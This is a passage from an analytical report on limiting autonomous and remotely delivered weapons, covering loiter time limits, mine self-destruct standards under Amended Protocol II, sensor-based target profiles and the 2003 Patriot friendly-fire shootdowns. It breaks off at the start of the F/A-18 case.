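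Waiting can also improve human judgment. *Loitering Munitions* (2017), from the Center for the Study of the Drone, describes the main benefit of loitering as giving the person choosing the target time to decide when and what to strike. That benefit depends on someone watching through the munition's cameras. Otherwise, waiting only makes the information from before launch older.

### Short clocks and long clocks

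A longer search allows more time for an enemy radar to switch on, but also for something to happen that would make an attack wrong, such as refugees stopping nearby. As a simple model, suppose the radar switches on at random, on average once every three hours. The chance that it does so at least once in a search of T hours is 1 − e<sup>−T/3</sup>, or 28% for one hour and 95% for nine. If events that would make an attack wrong also occur at random, on average once every 20 hours, the chance of at least one is 5% in a one-hour search and 36% in a nine-hour search.

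An enemy who knows the limit can make a short search even less useful by keeping the radar off until the hour has passed. The munition would still suppress the radar for that hour, but a commander who needs the airspace open all day would want a longer search.

The commander could instead launch nine munitions in turn, each with a one-hour limit. If planners check the area just before every launch, no munition relies on information much more than an hour old. But the force may use up nine munitions instead of one, and each unused warhead has to come down safely. Commanders under pressure may also launch several at once to make the most of a short window, which puts more warheads in the air without another check.

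The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a US weapon that could fly up to 70 miles (113 km) and search 62 square miles (161 km²) for missile launchers. It attacked any object that matched its target library. Work reports that it passed its tests, but the Department of Defense never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search became larger or longer. A data link could have let an operator send the weapon further instructions, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

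A long wait may be acceptable where the surroundings change little. The US Navy's CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, was an anchored deep-water mine that listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected a matching sound. In Work's view, its risk of unintended engagement was extremely low because it ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects underwater around it, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. None of these conditions holds for a munition circling over a town, so the same waiting time would be much more dangerous.

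### How time limits fail

A clock that starts at launch can start too late, because the crew's information may already be old by then. Work describes the TASM's search area as covering the distance a ship could have moved since launch. If the last sighting was 20 minutes before launch, a ship at 30 knots could be anywhere in about 6,700 km² by the time the missile has flown for 30 minutes, nearly three times the area calculated from launch. Planners can avoid this mistake by recording the time of the sighting and measuring from that time.

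Loiter timers have a similar weakness if they start only when the munition reaches its search area. At 185 km/h, a flight to an area 200 km away takes about 65 minutes, so a one-hour search ends more than two hours after launch. If the navigation system fails and the software never registers the munition's arrival, the timer may not start at all. A second timer that starts at launch and ends the mission regardless of the first would cover both cases.

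Even if the timer works, the mechanism it triggers may fail or act late, as happened on Starship's first flight. Suppose a munition's self-destruct mechanism fails once in a hundred uses. If a force launches nine such munitions and none finds a target, the chance that at least one mechanism fails is about 9%. Launching more weapons with shorter limits therefore makes reliability more important. Amended Protocol II, the treaty on mines, sets numerical reliability standards for the timers of scattered mines.

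A time limit has no effect if the munition would run out of fuel before reaching it. A nine-hour limit on a munition with nine hours of fuel, for example, gives the commander no additional control. Fuel is also a poor substitute for a timer because the time left for searching depends on the distance to the target area. LOCAAS could search a larger area when its targets were closer because it arrived with more fuel. Without a separate timer, a crew that moved its launch point closer to the target area would lengthen the search, perhaps without intending to.

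The link between fuel and time is even weaker for munitions that can land and wait. According to Janes, the Rotem Alpha, a small four-rotor munition, flies for 60 minutes but can perch for up to 24 hours while sending video to its operator. If no target appears, the crew can recover it. An autonomous weapon with the same ability would need a timer that kept running on the ground, because its flight endurance would barely indicate how long it remained a threat.

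## Self-destruct and self-deactivation rules for remotely delivered mines

Mines detonate without an operator, and governments have had rules since 1907 on how long they may remain active. The US Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive on autonomous weapons, but the mine rules are relevant to these weapons because one treaty, Amended Protocol II, sets a numerical limit on how often a time limit may fail.

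### The one-hour rule of 1907

A naval contact mine explodes when a ship's hull strikes it. If the mine drifts freely, that ship may be a neutral merchant vessel far from any battle. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 therefore prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

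The hour starts when human control ends, not when the mine enters the water. The rule for anchored mines is similar but much vaguer. Belligerents promise to do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time". If they stop monitoring the mines, they must tell shipowners where the danger zones are as soon as military needs permit.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 applies only if every belligerent in a war is a party to it. A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. States whose mines did not meet its standard had to convert them as soon as possible, but the convention set no deadline. It also does not cover influence mines, which sense a ship without touching it. Even so, the study concludes that the convention has shaped customary law on sea mines.

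### What Amended Protocol II requires

The rules for remotely delivered land mines are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, usually called Amended Protocol II. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols each restrict a type of weapon. Article 2 defines a remotely delivered mine as one delivered by artillery, missile, rocket, mortar or similar means, or dropped from an aircraft. The definition excludes mines delivered by a land-based launcher from less than 500 metres away, provided that their use follows the protocol's other rules.

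The same article defines three ways for a mine's active life to end:

- a self-destruction mechanism automatically destroys the mine;
- a self-neutralisation mechanism makes the mine inoperable but leaves it in place;
- self-deactivation makes the mine inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

Self-deactivation is a good back-up because a battery runs down even if the mine's timer has failed, though the explosive stays on the ground.

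Article 6 prohibits remotely delivered anti-personnel mines that do not meet the standard in paragraph 3 of the Technical Annex. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. Each mine must also have a self-deactivation feature, so that at most one activated mine in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days.

Forces that lay anti-personnel mines by hand can either meet the same standard or put long-lived mines in a marked and fenced area, which soldiers must monitor and clear before leaving. The protocol thus accepts human monitoring in place of a timer, but only for mines that soldiers are close enough to guard. A force that fires mines 20 km into enemy territory cannot fence or watch them, so it must use timers. Monitoring fails if enemy action drives the soldiers out. Their duty to monitor and clear the area then lapses, and the long-lived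 mines are left unguarded, with no timer to disable them.

| Type of mine | Limit on active life | Alternative to a timer | Must detectors be able to find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, remotely delivered | At most 10% fail to self-destruct by day 30; at most 0.1% function at day 120 | None | Yes |
| Anti-personnel, hand-laid | Same standard | Marked, fenced and monitored area | Yes |
| Anti-vehicle, remotely delivered | Self-destruction or self-neutralisation, plus self-deactivation, "to the extent feasible" | No timer needed if not feasible | No |
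| Anti-vehicle, hand-laid | None | Not applicable | No |

The rule for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines is much weaker. It sets no failure rate and no number of days. The mine should stop functioning when it no longer serves the military purpose for which the force placed it, and the force judges when that is. The words "to the extent feasible" also let a state argue that equipping older mines with self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms is impracticable. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining's *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* notes that this is the protocol's only rule specific to anti-vehicle mines.

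### The arithmetic for 1,000 mines

Suppose a force scatters 1,000 anti-personnel mines and all of them arm. Up to 100 may still be live after 30 days, and one after 120 days. The back-up may therefore fail in about 1 of the 100 mines whose self-destruct mechanism has already failed:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The limit of one in 1,000 covers both mechanisms together, so a more reliable self-destruct mechanism allows a less reliable back-up. If 2% of the mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in 1 in 20 of those. The standard sets no limit for the days between the two deadlines, so every mine that fails to self-destruct may stay live until shortly before day 120.

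When timers are short, the few mines that fail can account for most of the danger. If 1,000 mines have four-hour timers, and 2% of them fail and stay live for 120 days, the 980 that work are live for a combined total of about 163 days and the 20 that fail for 2,400 days. Cutting the timer to two hours would reduce the overall total by about 82 days, while halving the failure rate would reduce it by about 1,200.

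Both limits apply only to activated mines. A mine that lands badly and never arms does not count as a failure, even though its explosive charge remains on the ground.

The standard would be far too loose for loitering munitions. In the earlier example of nine munitions that find no target, a 10% failure rate would raise the chance that at least one fails to self-destruct from about 9% to 61%.

### Recording, warning and deferral

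Under Amended Protocol II, forces must record the estimated location and area of remotely delivered mines, normally by the coordinates of the corner points. They must also record the number and type of mines, the date and time of laying, and the self-destruction periods. The corner points outline the area where the mines probably landed but, unlike a geofence, do not confine the mines to that area.

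Deminers need these records to know when the mines should have self-destructed or deactivated. US bomb-disposal procedures for one type of scattered mine call for waiting 22 days, which is the longest timer setting of 15 days plus a 50% safety factor. Deminers need the date of laying to know when that wait ends.

Armed forces may find this duty hard to meet in a fast-moving war. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examines American mine use in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before governments agreed the amended protocol. It cites an Army report that the Air Force flew more than 35 minelaying missions without reporting or recording them. Ground units later discovered they were manoeuvring through minefields. Without records of these minefields, US forces could hardly have warned Iraqi or Kuwaiti civilians about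 them either.

The protocol requires effective advance warning of any mine delivery that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". That exception could cover many uses of these mines, since a force trying to cut off a retreating column has little reason to announce where the mines will fall.

When joining the protocol, a state could declare that it would defer compliance with the technical standard for older mines by up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force. The protocol entered into force in December 1998, so the last deferrals ended in December 2007. During a deferral, older remotely delivered anti-personnel mines needed only one of the two mechanisms, self-destruction or self-deactivation. With self-destruction alone, 100 mines in 1,000 could have stayed live for years.

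### Who checks the standard

The Technical Annex sets requirements for how manufacturers design and build a mine, but no limit on how many mines may remain in a particular field. So if 150 out of 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct in deep mud, that alone does not prove a breach. An investigator would have to show that the design was inadequate, and the best evidence would be the manufacturer's test results.

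No outside body is responsible for examining the self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms, and the protocol neither prescribes a test nor requires states to publish data. States submit annual reports, which may describe steps taken to meet the technical requirements, and undertake to consult each other about problems. They must also take steps to punish people who break the rules and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians, but this does little to detect badly made timers.

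The limit of one in 1,000 matches the figure for rocket destruct systems, but it is much easier to test on mines, because a manufacturer can lay the 3,000 or so that must all work to show compliance with 95% confidence. For the 10% limit, 29 mines without a failure give the same confidence. The main difficulty is making the test resemble a battlefield, where mines land on rocks, sink into sand and go through heat and frost.

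### What US tests and Kuwaiti clearance found

GAO reports that most US scatterable mines have three timer settings: 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days. A 1998 Army manual describes how they work. At launch, the mine must receive a physical signal, such as spin, and an electronic signal, which also starts the self-destruct timer. After a delay in which it comes to rest, the mine tests its circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and self-destruct immediately. The others should self-destruct after 80% to 100% of the set time. Mines with a 15-day setting therefore explode at unpredictable times from day 12 onwards, which endangers anyone nearby.

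The Department of Defense claimed that the self-destruct mechanism works 99.99% of the time and the battery back-up more than 99.999% of the time. Over 14 years, it tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground and found no live ones afterwards. This makes a failure rate above about 1 in 22,000 unlikely under the same conditions. In 2020, officials cited a 6 in 1 million chance that an anti-personnel mine would still be active after its set period (The Washington Times, 2020). On these figures, US mines are far more reliable than the protocol requires.

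US forces reported scattering about 118,000 mines in the Gulf War, nearly all of them from Gator, an air-dropped system that mixes anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. If one in 10,000 had failed, about 12 would have remained, but Conventional Munitions Systems, a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of Kuwait, reported finding 1,977.

The Department of Defense rejected this evidence in its reply to GAO's draft. It objected that CMS had reported 746 RAAM mines, an artillery-fired anti-tank type, although US forces had fired only 432, and that GAO was confusing mines with other unexploded ordnance. GAO answered that the department had offered no alternative data, and that the department's own mine programme manager had visited the clearance work and judged CMS's records thorough and accurate.

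The objection about RAAM is good, and GAO concedes that the discrepancy is unresolved. But in only one sector, CMS also counted 1,046 Gator mines, 0.9% of the 116,770 that US aircraft reportedly dropped. Unless the crews misidentified nearly all of them or the aircraft dropped many more than the records show, far more than one mine in 10,000 was left on the ground.

Part of the gap may come from counting different things, as the evidence in GAO's report suggests.

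| Evidence | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proving-ground tests | Live mines left afterwards | None of almost 67,000 |
| Army manual, 1998 | Mines that fail to self-destruct as intended | 2–5% |
| Army study, 2000 | RAAM duds | Over 7% with short timers, over 10% with long ones |
| Test of the Volcano mine dispenser | Failures of any kind | 66 of 564, including one hazardous dud |
| CMS clearance in Kuwait | US scatterable mines found | 1,977 in one sector |

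The proving-ground figure covers only mines that armed, whereas CMS counted every mine it found. In Gator tests, 3% of the anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing did not arm. If 3% of the Gator mines dropped in the war had failed to arm, about 3,500 would have been left on the battlefield, more than three times the number CMS found in its sector. So most of the mines CMS found could have been ones that never armed, which do not count against the department's claim or the protocol's limits.

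This would not have made them safe to handle. One anti-tank mine in the Gator tests did not explode when triggered but activated when someone picked it up and shook it. CMS staff told GAO that they had seen what they believed were Gator mines exploding for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, when the batteries should have been dead for months. They suspected that the desert heat was the cause.

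The Kuwaiti evidence is still fairly favourable to timers, but it gives much less support to the claim that self-destructing mines leave no hazard behind. Even with a 5% failure rate, 118,000 mines would leave about 5,900 for deminers to find, compared with nearly all of them without timers.

### Scattered mines in Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, Russia has used the POM-3, a rocket-delivered anti-personnel mine with a seismic sensor that responds to footsteps and a self-destruct timer. Russia is a party to Amended Protocol II but does not have to publish test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the POM-3 meets the 30-day and 120-day limits. The basic version of the PFM-1, a small plastic Soviet-designed mine also found in the war, has no self-destruct mechanism, so the protocol prohibits delivering it remotely even where there are no civilians.

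In November 2024, the United States decided to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. Officials said the mines were meant to counter Russia's growing reliance on infantry, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*. They described the mines as non-persistent, the US term for mines that both self-destruct and self-deactivate. The main public evidence on how well these mechanisms work still comes from proving grounds and Kuwait, because a count like CMS's requires crews to search a whole area systematically after the fighting.

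In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian media published pictures of mines near Shiraz. CBS News reported that independent experts had identified them as BLU-91/B mines, the anti-tank type in the Gator system, and that the United States was the only party to the war known to have this system. CBS could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment.

The BLU-91/B has a magnetic fuze and three self-destruct settings, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal, a database of weapons photographed in conflicts. A large vehicle should set it off, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a weapons investigator's warning that these mines sometimes detonate when civilians move them. Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026) reports that one man was killed this way when he picked up a mine that had landed near his car. If the report is accurate, the mine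 killed him without any failure of its timer, and mines of this type are subject only to the protocol's weaker rule.

### The dispute over mines with timers

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct or self-deactivate, even within hours. More than 160 states have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

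Supporters of non-persistent mines argue that most of the harm comes from mines that outlast the war. If a mine stops working after four hours or 15 days, farmers can return to the land and an army can move through its own minefield. Mines also let a small force hold ground it lacks the soldiers to guard. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called them a "force multiplier" in a December 2025 memo.

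Opponents reply that the timers fail more often than governments admit, and that a mine is indiscriminate as long as it is live. A complete ban is also easier to check. An inspector who finds an anti-personnel mine in a depot can immediately establish a breach of the Ottawa Convention, but would need test data to show that the mine's timer is too unreliable for Amended Protocol II.

Mines and other explosives left behind from war killed nearly 2,000 people in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. This total combines old and new mines, with and without timers, and other munitions. It is strong evidence of the harm that persistent explosives cause, but gives little indication of how much of that harm non-persistent mines would avoid.

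There is also little evidence of military benefit. GAO found no service report that attributed any Iraqi losses to the mines US forces used in 1991. However, the records were incomplete, and a minefield can succeed without causing casualties by making an enemy take another route. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, argues that the United States faces no military threat against which mines are useful on balance. That argument is harder to make for a country with a long land border and a larger neighbour.

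### Why talks on anti-vehicle mines stalled in 2006

The Ottawa Convention does not ban anti-vehicle mines, so supporters of stricter rules for them turned to the CCW. By the CCW's review conference in November 2006, governments had spent about five years discussing requirements that ordinary detectors be able to find the mines and that the mines' active life be limited, at least outside marked and guarded areas. The United States backed both requirements. Russia, China and Pakistan were among the states that objected, and because the CCW works by consensus, their objections prevented an agreement.

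A limited active life is hardest on a state that relies on minefields to protect a long border. Such a state wants its mines to stop tanks for years, and mines that lasted only 120 days would need replacing three times a year. It could guard the whole border with soldiers instead, but the mines were meant to reduce the number of soldiers needed. This objection is weaker for scattered mines, which forces usually fire in response to a particular attack and can fire again.

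Plastic mines with very little metal are hard for enemy engineers to find, but equally hard for deminers after the war. At the 2015 meeting that GICHD reported on, the Australian brigadier William Sowry doubted that making mines hard to detect has much military benefit, because armies under pressure prefer to breach a minefield quickly with machines. If mines had to be detectable, states with large stocks of these plastic mines would have to pay to modify or replace them.

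About two dozen governments, including the United States, declared in 2006 that they would follow stricter rules as national policy. The states whose refusal had blocked the agreement were not among them. By the 2015 meeting, there was still no requirement that anti-vehicle mines be detectable or that hand-laid ones have a limited life.

Research presented at that meeting recorded 137 incidents with anti-vehicle mines in the first nine months of 2015, which killed 232 people and injured 259. Civilians made up 54% of the casualties. In Cambodia, these mines caused more than 57% of mine casualties between 2010 and 2014, as farmers took ploughs and harvesters onto routes unused for years. A 120-day limit would have prevented the Cambodian accidents if the Khmer Rouge, who laid the mines, had obeyed it.

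### US policy and the Ottawa withdrawals

US policy has moved back and forth between limiting where anti-personnel mines may be used and limiting how long they last. President Clinton declined to sign the Ottawa Convention because it would have ruled out mines in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2004, the Bush administration announced that US forces would use persistent mines only in that zone until 2010, and would not use them anywhere after that. This left them free to use mines with timers elsewhere.

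President Obama restricted all U.S. use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014. The first Trump administration lifted this limit in 2020 for mines with timers, as the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* recounts, and President Biden restored it in 2022. His 2024 decision to send mines to Ukraine was an exception to his own ban on transfers.

Hegseth's memo of 2 December 2025 removed the geographic limit again. It rescinded the instructions for carrying out Biden's policy and ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days. Under the interim rule reported by the Daily Herald, US forces may use remotely delivered anti-personnel mines only if these have compliant self-destruction and self-deactivation features. In the memo, Hegseth also promised steps to limit civilian harm and case-by-case restrictions on use. A mechanism inside the mine and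 commanders' decisions in each conflict have thus replaced a general rule about place. Amnesty International USA warned that the change would put more civilians at risk and weaken the prohibition for other countries too.

Five European states have left the Ottawa Convention, citing the threat from Russia: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five are still parties to Amended Protocol II. The percentages in its Technical Annex were redundant for them while the Ottawa Convention barred them from using anti-personnel mines at all, but now determine which of these mines they may scatter.

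Ukraine tried to suspend the Mine Ban Treaty instead. The other parties rejected this and affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The treaty also does not allow a state to withdraw while it is in an armed conflict. In the other parties' view, therefore, Ukraine may not use even the non-persistent mines it received from the United States.

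### What a timer cannot do

A timer shortens the period in which a mine can kill but does not affect whom it kills during that period. Amended Protocol II defines an anti-personnel mine by its response to the presence, proximity or contact of "a person", and the fuze is no more specific. A pressure plate reacts to weight, a tripwire to a pull and a seismic sensor to ground vibrations.

The magnetic fuze of an anti-tank mine is more selective, since someone walking past normally carries too little metal to trigger it. But it does not identify the vehicle or the people inside. Participants at the GICHD meeting heard about an anti-vehicle mine in South Sudan that killed six people and wounded ten when a commercial bus hit it.

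Suppose a force scatters anti-personnel mines with four-hour timers across a track to stop enemy infantry, and a family fleeing the fighting walks down it in the second hour. Soldiers watching the track could shout a warning. If nobody is there, the family's safety depends on where they step, because anyone, including a child, can set off a live mine.

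## Target limits: restricting a weapon to certain classes of object

Even a pressure mine that explodes under anything heavier than 10 kg has a target profile, but the profile is crude, and a goat can match it. More advanced weapons have better sensors, and some of their profiles fit the intended targets closely. Engineers still have to describe a class of object using readings that a sensor can take, and those readings capture only part of what the commander means by that class.

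Richard Moyes's *Target profiles* (2019), a paper for the British campaign group Article 36, examines the consequences of restricting a weapon to certain classes of object. A gunner who fires a shell at a set of coordinates chooses a place and a time, and can aim at anything that has a location. A weapon with a target profile instead strikes whatever produces data that matches the profile, which always only approximates what its designers intended.

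### How "air-defence radars" becomes a list of readings

When a commander orders an attack on air-defence radars, each target must be a radar, serve air defence, belong to the enemy and be lawful to attack at that moment. An anti-radar seeker measures the frequency, length and spacing of a radar's pulses, and how its beam sweeps. Engineers take reference values for these properties from recordings of known radars, allow some tolerance around each, and store the resulting ranges in the weapon's library.

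A match is good evidence of the radar's model, and therefore its function, but much poorer evidence of who owns it. Russia and Ukraine both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, so a library entry for its radars could match equipment on either side.

Other sensors lose different parts of the commander's meaning.

| Method | What the sensor measures | Example | What a match leaves open |
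|---|---|---|---|
| Emission | Frequency and timing of radar pulses | Harpy loitering munition | Who operates the radar, and what is beside it |
| Acoustic | Sound of engines and propellers | CAPTOR mine | Whose submarine it is, if both sides use similar ones |
| Radar | Strength, shape and movement of an echo | Brimstone missile | Which side owns the vehicle |
| Heat | Hot areas and their outline | SMArt 155 artillery shell | Whether the crew has abandoned the vehicle |
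| Image | Pattern of visible or infrared light | Naval Strike Missile | Whether the ship has surrendered |

Profiles also differ in how many kinds of object they match. As Article 36 notes, an acoustic profile of one enemy ship might match almost nothing else, whereas a profile based on engine heat would cover civilian cars as well as armoured vehicles. Designers can narrow a heat profile by adding a second sensor. The German SMArt 155 combines heat sensing with radar, so a warm object must also return a matching radar echo.

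Commanders do not need to know the exact threshold for each sensor, but they do need to know everything likely to trigger an attack, including things nobody wants to hit. That knowledge has to come from testing. If engineers test a heat profile only on tanks and then tell commanders that the weapon attacks tanks, they leave out the most important information, which is what else it might attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues for certifying military AI before the government awards a contract, on the grounds that brittleness and opacity are design problems that operators can do little about once a system is in service.

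### Image recognition and changed conditions

An engineer can read the list of frequencies in an emission profile. Image recognition is often harder to inspect because it relies on machine learning, in which developers train software on many labelled pictures until it sorts new ones correctly. The developers do not specify what a tank looks like, and they may be unable to find out which features the software uses. It may use the outline of the turret, or the muddy field in which most of the training pictures were taken.

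The resulting mistakes are hard to predict. Article 36 points out that an object that triggers a false match may look nothing like the target to a person. A commander can guess that a heat sensor might mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, but cannot guess in the same way what an image classifier might mistake for one.

People also use knowledge that is not in the picture. A soldier who sees a tank with its hatches open and grass growing through its tracks can conclude that nobody is using it, even if he has never seen one in that state. Image software assigns the picture to one of the classes its developers defined, and a high score for "tank" does not mean the tank is worth attacking.

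In the war in Ukraine, Russian crews have welded cages over their turrets and enclosed some tanks in sheet-metal sheds to protect them from drones. Software trained only on pre-war photographs might fail to recognize these vehicles. If developers broadened the target profile to include metal sheds on tracks, it might also match farm or construction machinery. Snow, smoke, dusk and unfamiliar camera angles cause similar difficulties, so a high score on a test set of clear daytime pictures is weak evidence of performance at the front.

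Both armies also put out dummy guns and launchers. A good decoy causes a false match, which usually wastes a munition. The harm is greater if the decoy stands near houses, because the weapon then endangers residents without any military gain.

Some attack drones in Ukraine use image software more narrowly. The operator marks a vehicle on a screen, and the software follows that vehicle if jamming cuts the link during the final approach. Tracking one object for a few seconds is much easier than searching a district for anything that looks like a tank, and a person has already judged whether the vehicle is a proper target.

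### Objects only, objects by nature and objects by use

Governments and campaigners often speak of confining autonomous weapons to "military objects", but this can mean several different limits.

The loosest target limit allows only profiles of objects, not of people. Article 36 supports it partly on moral grounds, because a weapon that uses a profile of people reduces a person to a few data points before killing them. A practical reason is that soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded may not lawfully be attacked, yet their size, heat and clothing may be the same as just before they surrendered or were wounded. The ICRC and others want a treaty to ban weapons that target people. Moyes distinguishes this from a ban on harming people, since a weapon that attacks only vehicles will still kill the drivers. An objects-only limit would also permit a profile that matched buses.

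A tighter limit allows attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and air-defence radars. Their design is closely tied to their function, so a sensor can detect evidence of their military status. The ICRC (2026) recommended this restriction in a working paper for the UN expert talks. Judgment is still needed because the law of war also requires an attack on an object to offer a definite military advantage at the time, and destroying an abandoned tank may offer none.

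Other objects become military through their use. A lorry may deliver shells to a gun battery at 14:00 and collect families from a village at 14:20, with the same outline, engine heat and radar echo on both trips. A bridge likewise looks the same in the morning, when tanks cross it, and in the afternoon, when only villagers do. People usually learn of the change in purpose from reports, observation over time or intercepted messages. A better camera might show the load on an open lorry, but not one under a tarpaulin.

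If a weapon's target limit is "lorries", most of the protection for civilians has to come from other limits. Planners might restrict the weapon to a few minutes over a short stretch of road behind enemy lines where observers have seen only military traffic. The same target limit on a main road would give civilians almost no protection.

### False positives, false negatives and rare targets

A narrow target profile causes the weapon to fail to match more intended targets (false negatives), because a real target may look slightly different from the stored pattern. A broad profile causes it to match more things the commander did not intend to attack (false positives), so it requires stricter limits on where and when the weapon operates.

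False positives can occur even if every sensor works perfectly. Suppose a munition attacks the first warm vehicle engine it finds in an area with 5 armoured vehicles and 45 civilian cars. If it is equally likely to find any of them first, it has a 10% chance of hitting an armoured vehicle. A more accurate heat sensor would not help, because the cars also have warm engines. The planners need a different target profile or area.

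Even a good profile produces mostly wrong matches if real targets are rare enough. Let M be the number of military vehicles in an area and C the number of civilian ones. Let s be the share of military vehicles that the software correctly matches, and f the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly matches. Then:

share of matches that are wrong = fC / (sM + fC)

Suppose the software matches 99% of tanks and wrongly matches 1% of civilian vehicles. The area contains 10 tanks, and the number of civilian vehicles varies.

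| Civilian vehicles | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 500 | 9.9 | 5 | 34% |
| 5,000 | 9.9 | 50 | 83% |

The software is the same in all three rows, and its maker could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for each. A test with equal numbers of tanks and cars would give a misleadingly good result, since only about 1 match in 100 would be wrong. With 5,000 civilian vehicles present, the software could mistake no more than about 1 in 4,500 of them for a tank if wrong matches were to be kept to 10% of all matches.

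Engineers can require a closer match before the weapon attacks. If this cut wrong matches to 1 in 5,000 civilian vehicles but also made the software miss half the tanks, the munitions would make about five correct matches and one wrong one. A commander short of munitions might welcome that trade. The crew of a ship under missile attack could not accept it, because a single missile that the software failed to recognize might sink the ship.

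A second check can help even more. If it also wrongly passes 1% of civilian vehicles and its errors are independent of the first check's, the 50 wrong matches fall to 0.5, or about 5% of all matches. But a second check adds little protection if it makes the same errors as the first, for example if both rely on cameras that mistake a certain kind of tractor for a tank.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre argues that human mistakes tend to be idiosyncratic, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same one. But thousands of munitions with the same faulty target profile may all attack the same kind of harmless object. An average error rate may not show that the errors all fall on, for example, one model of tractor in one farming district.

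### Exclusions for protected objects

Some participants in the international talks have suggested adding exclusions to a target profile. For example, the weapon would attack a tank-shaped object unless it also detected an ambulance or a red cross nearby. Such exclusions are hard to object to and could prevent some attacks that a simple profile would allow.

Article 36 objects to relying on such exclusions. The law of war presumes that objects are civilian unless evidence shows they are military, while a list of exclusions protects only what engineers thought to include and the sensors detect. Exclusions also shift responsibility from the commander to civilians, who would have to make themselves recognisable. Armed groups might learn that a red cross stops certain weapons and paint it on their own vehicles, which would weaken the protection it gives everyone else.

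Armed forces have long used identification friend or foe (IFF) systems to avoid attacking their own aircraft. An IFF system sends a radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct answer protects the aircraft, but a missing answer does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because its transponder may have failed.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists it among systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

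In this war, Patriot crews were assigned to defend against ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence role, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Aircraft were therefore outside Patriot's assigned target classes, but its software could misclassify them as missiles.

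#### The British Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings on how a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the pilot began his descent, the battery's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an IFF query and received no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator.

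Patriot's software classified missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. The programmed criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that an aircraft descending towards its own airfield could meet them. The board called the criteria "very broad" and concluded that they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

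Several other safeguards also failed:

- The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Without a warning, the crew had no reason to use the procedures for a failed transponder.
- The battery's equipment for encrypted IFF worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and so lacked the wider air picture that might have shown them a friendly aircraft.
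- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered generic threats instead of false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq.

The board believed the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the crew had followed their rules of engagement, and waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a real missile.

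US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. Its officials said the transponder's failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the attack. But some transponders are bound to fail in a large air campaign, whereas planners could have narrowed the missile criteria before the war. Narrower criteria, however, might have let through a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

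#### The US F/A-18

The Army responded to the first accident by keeping Patriot launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

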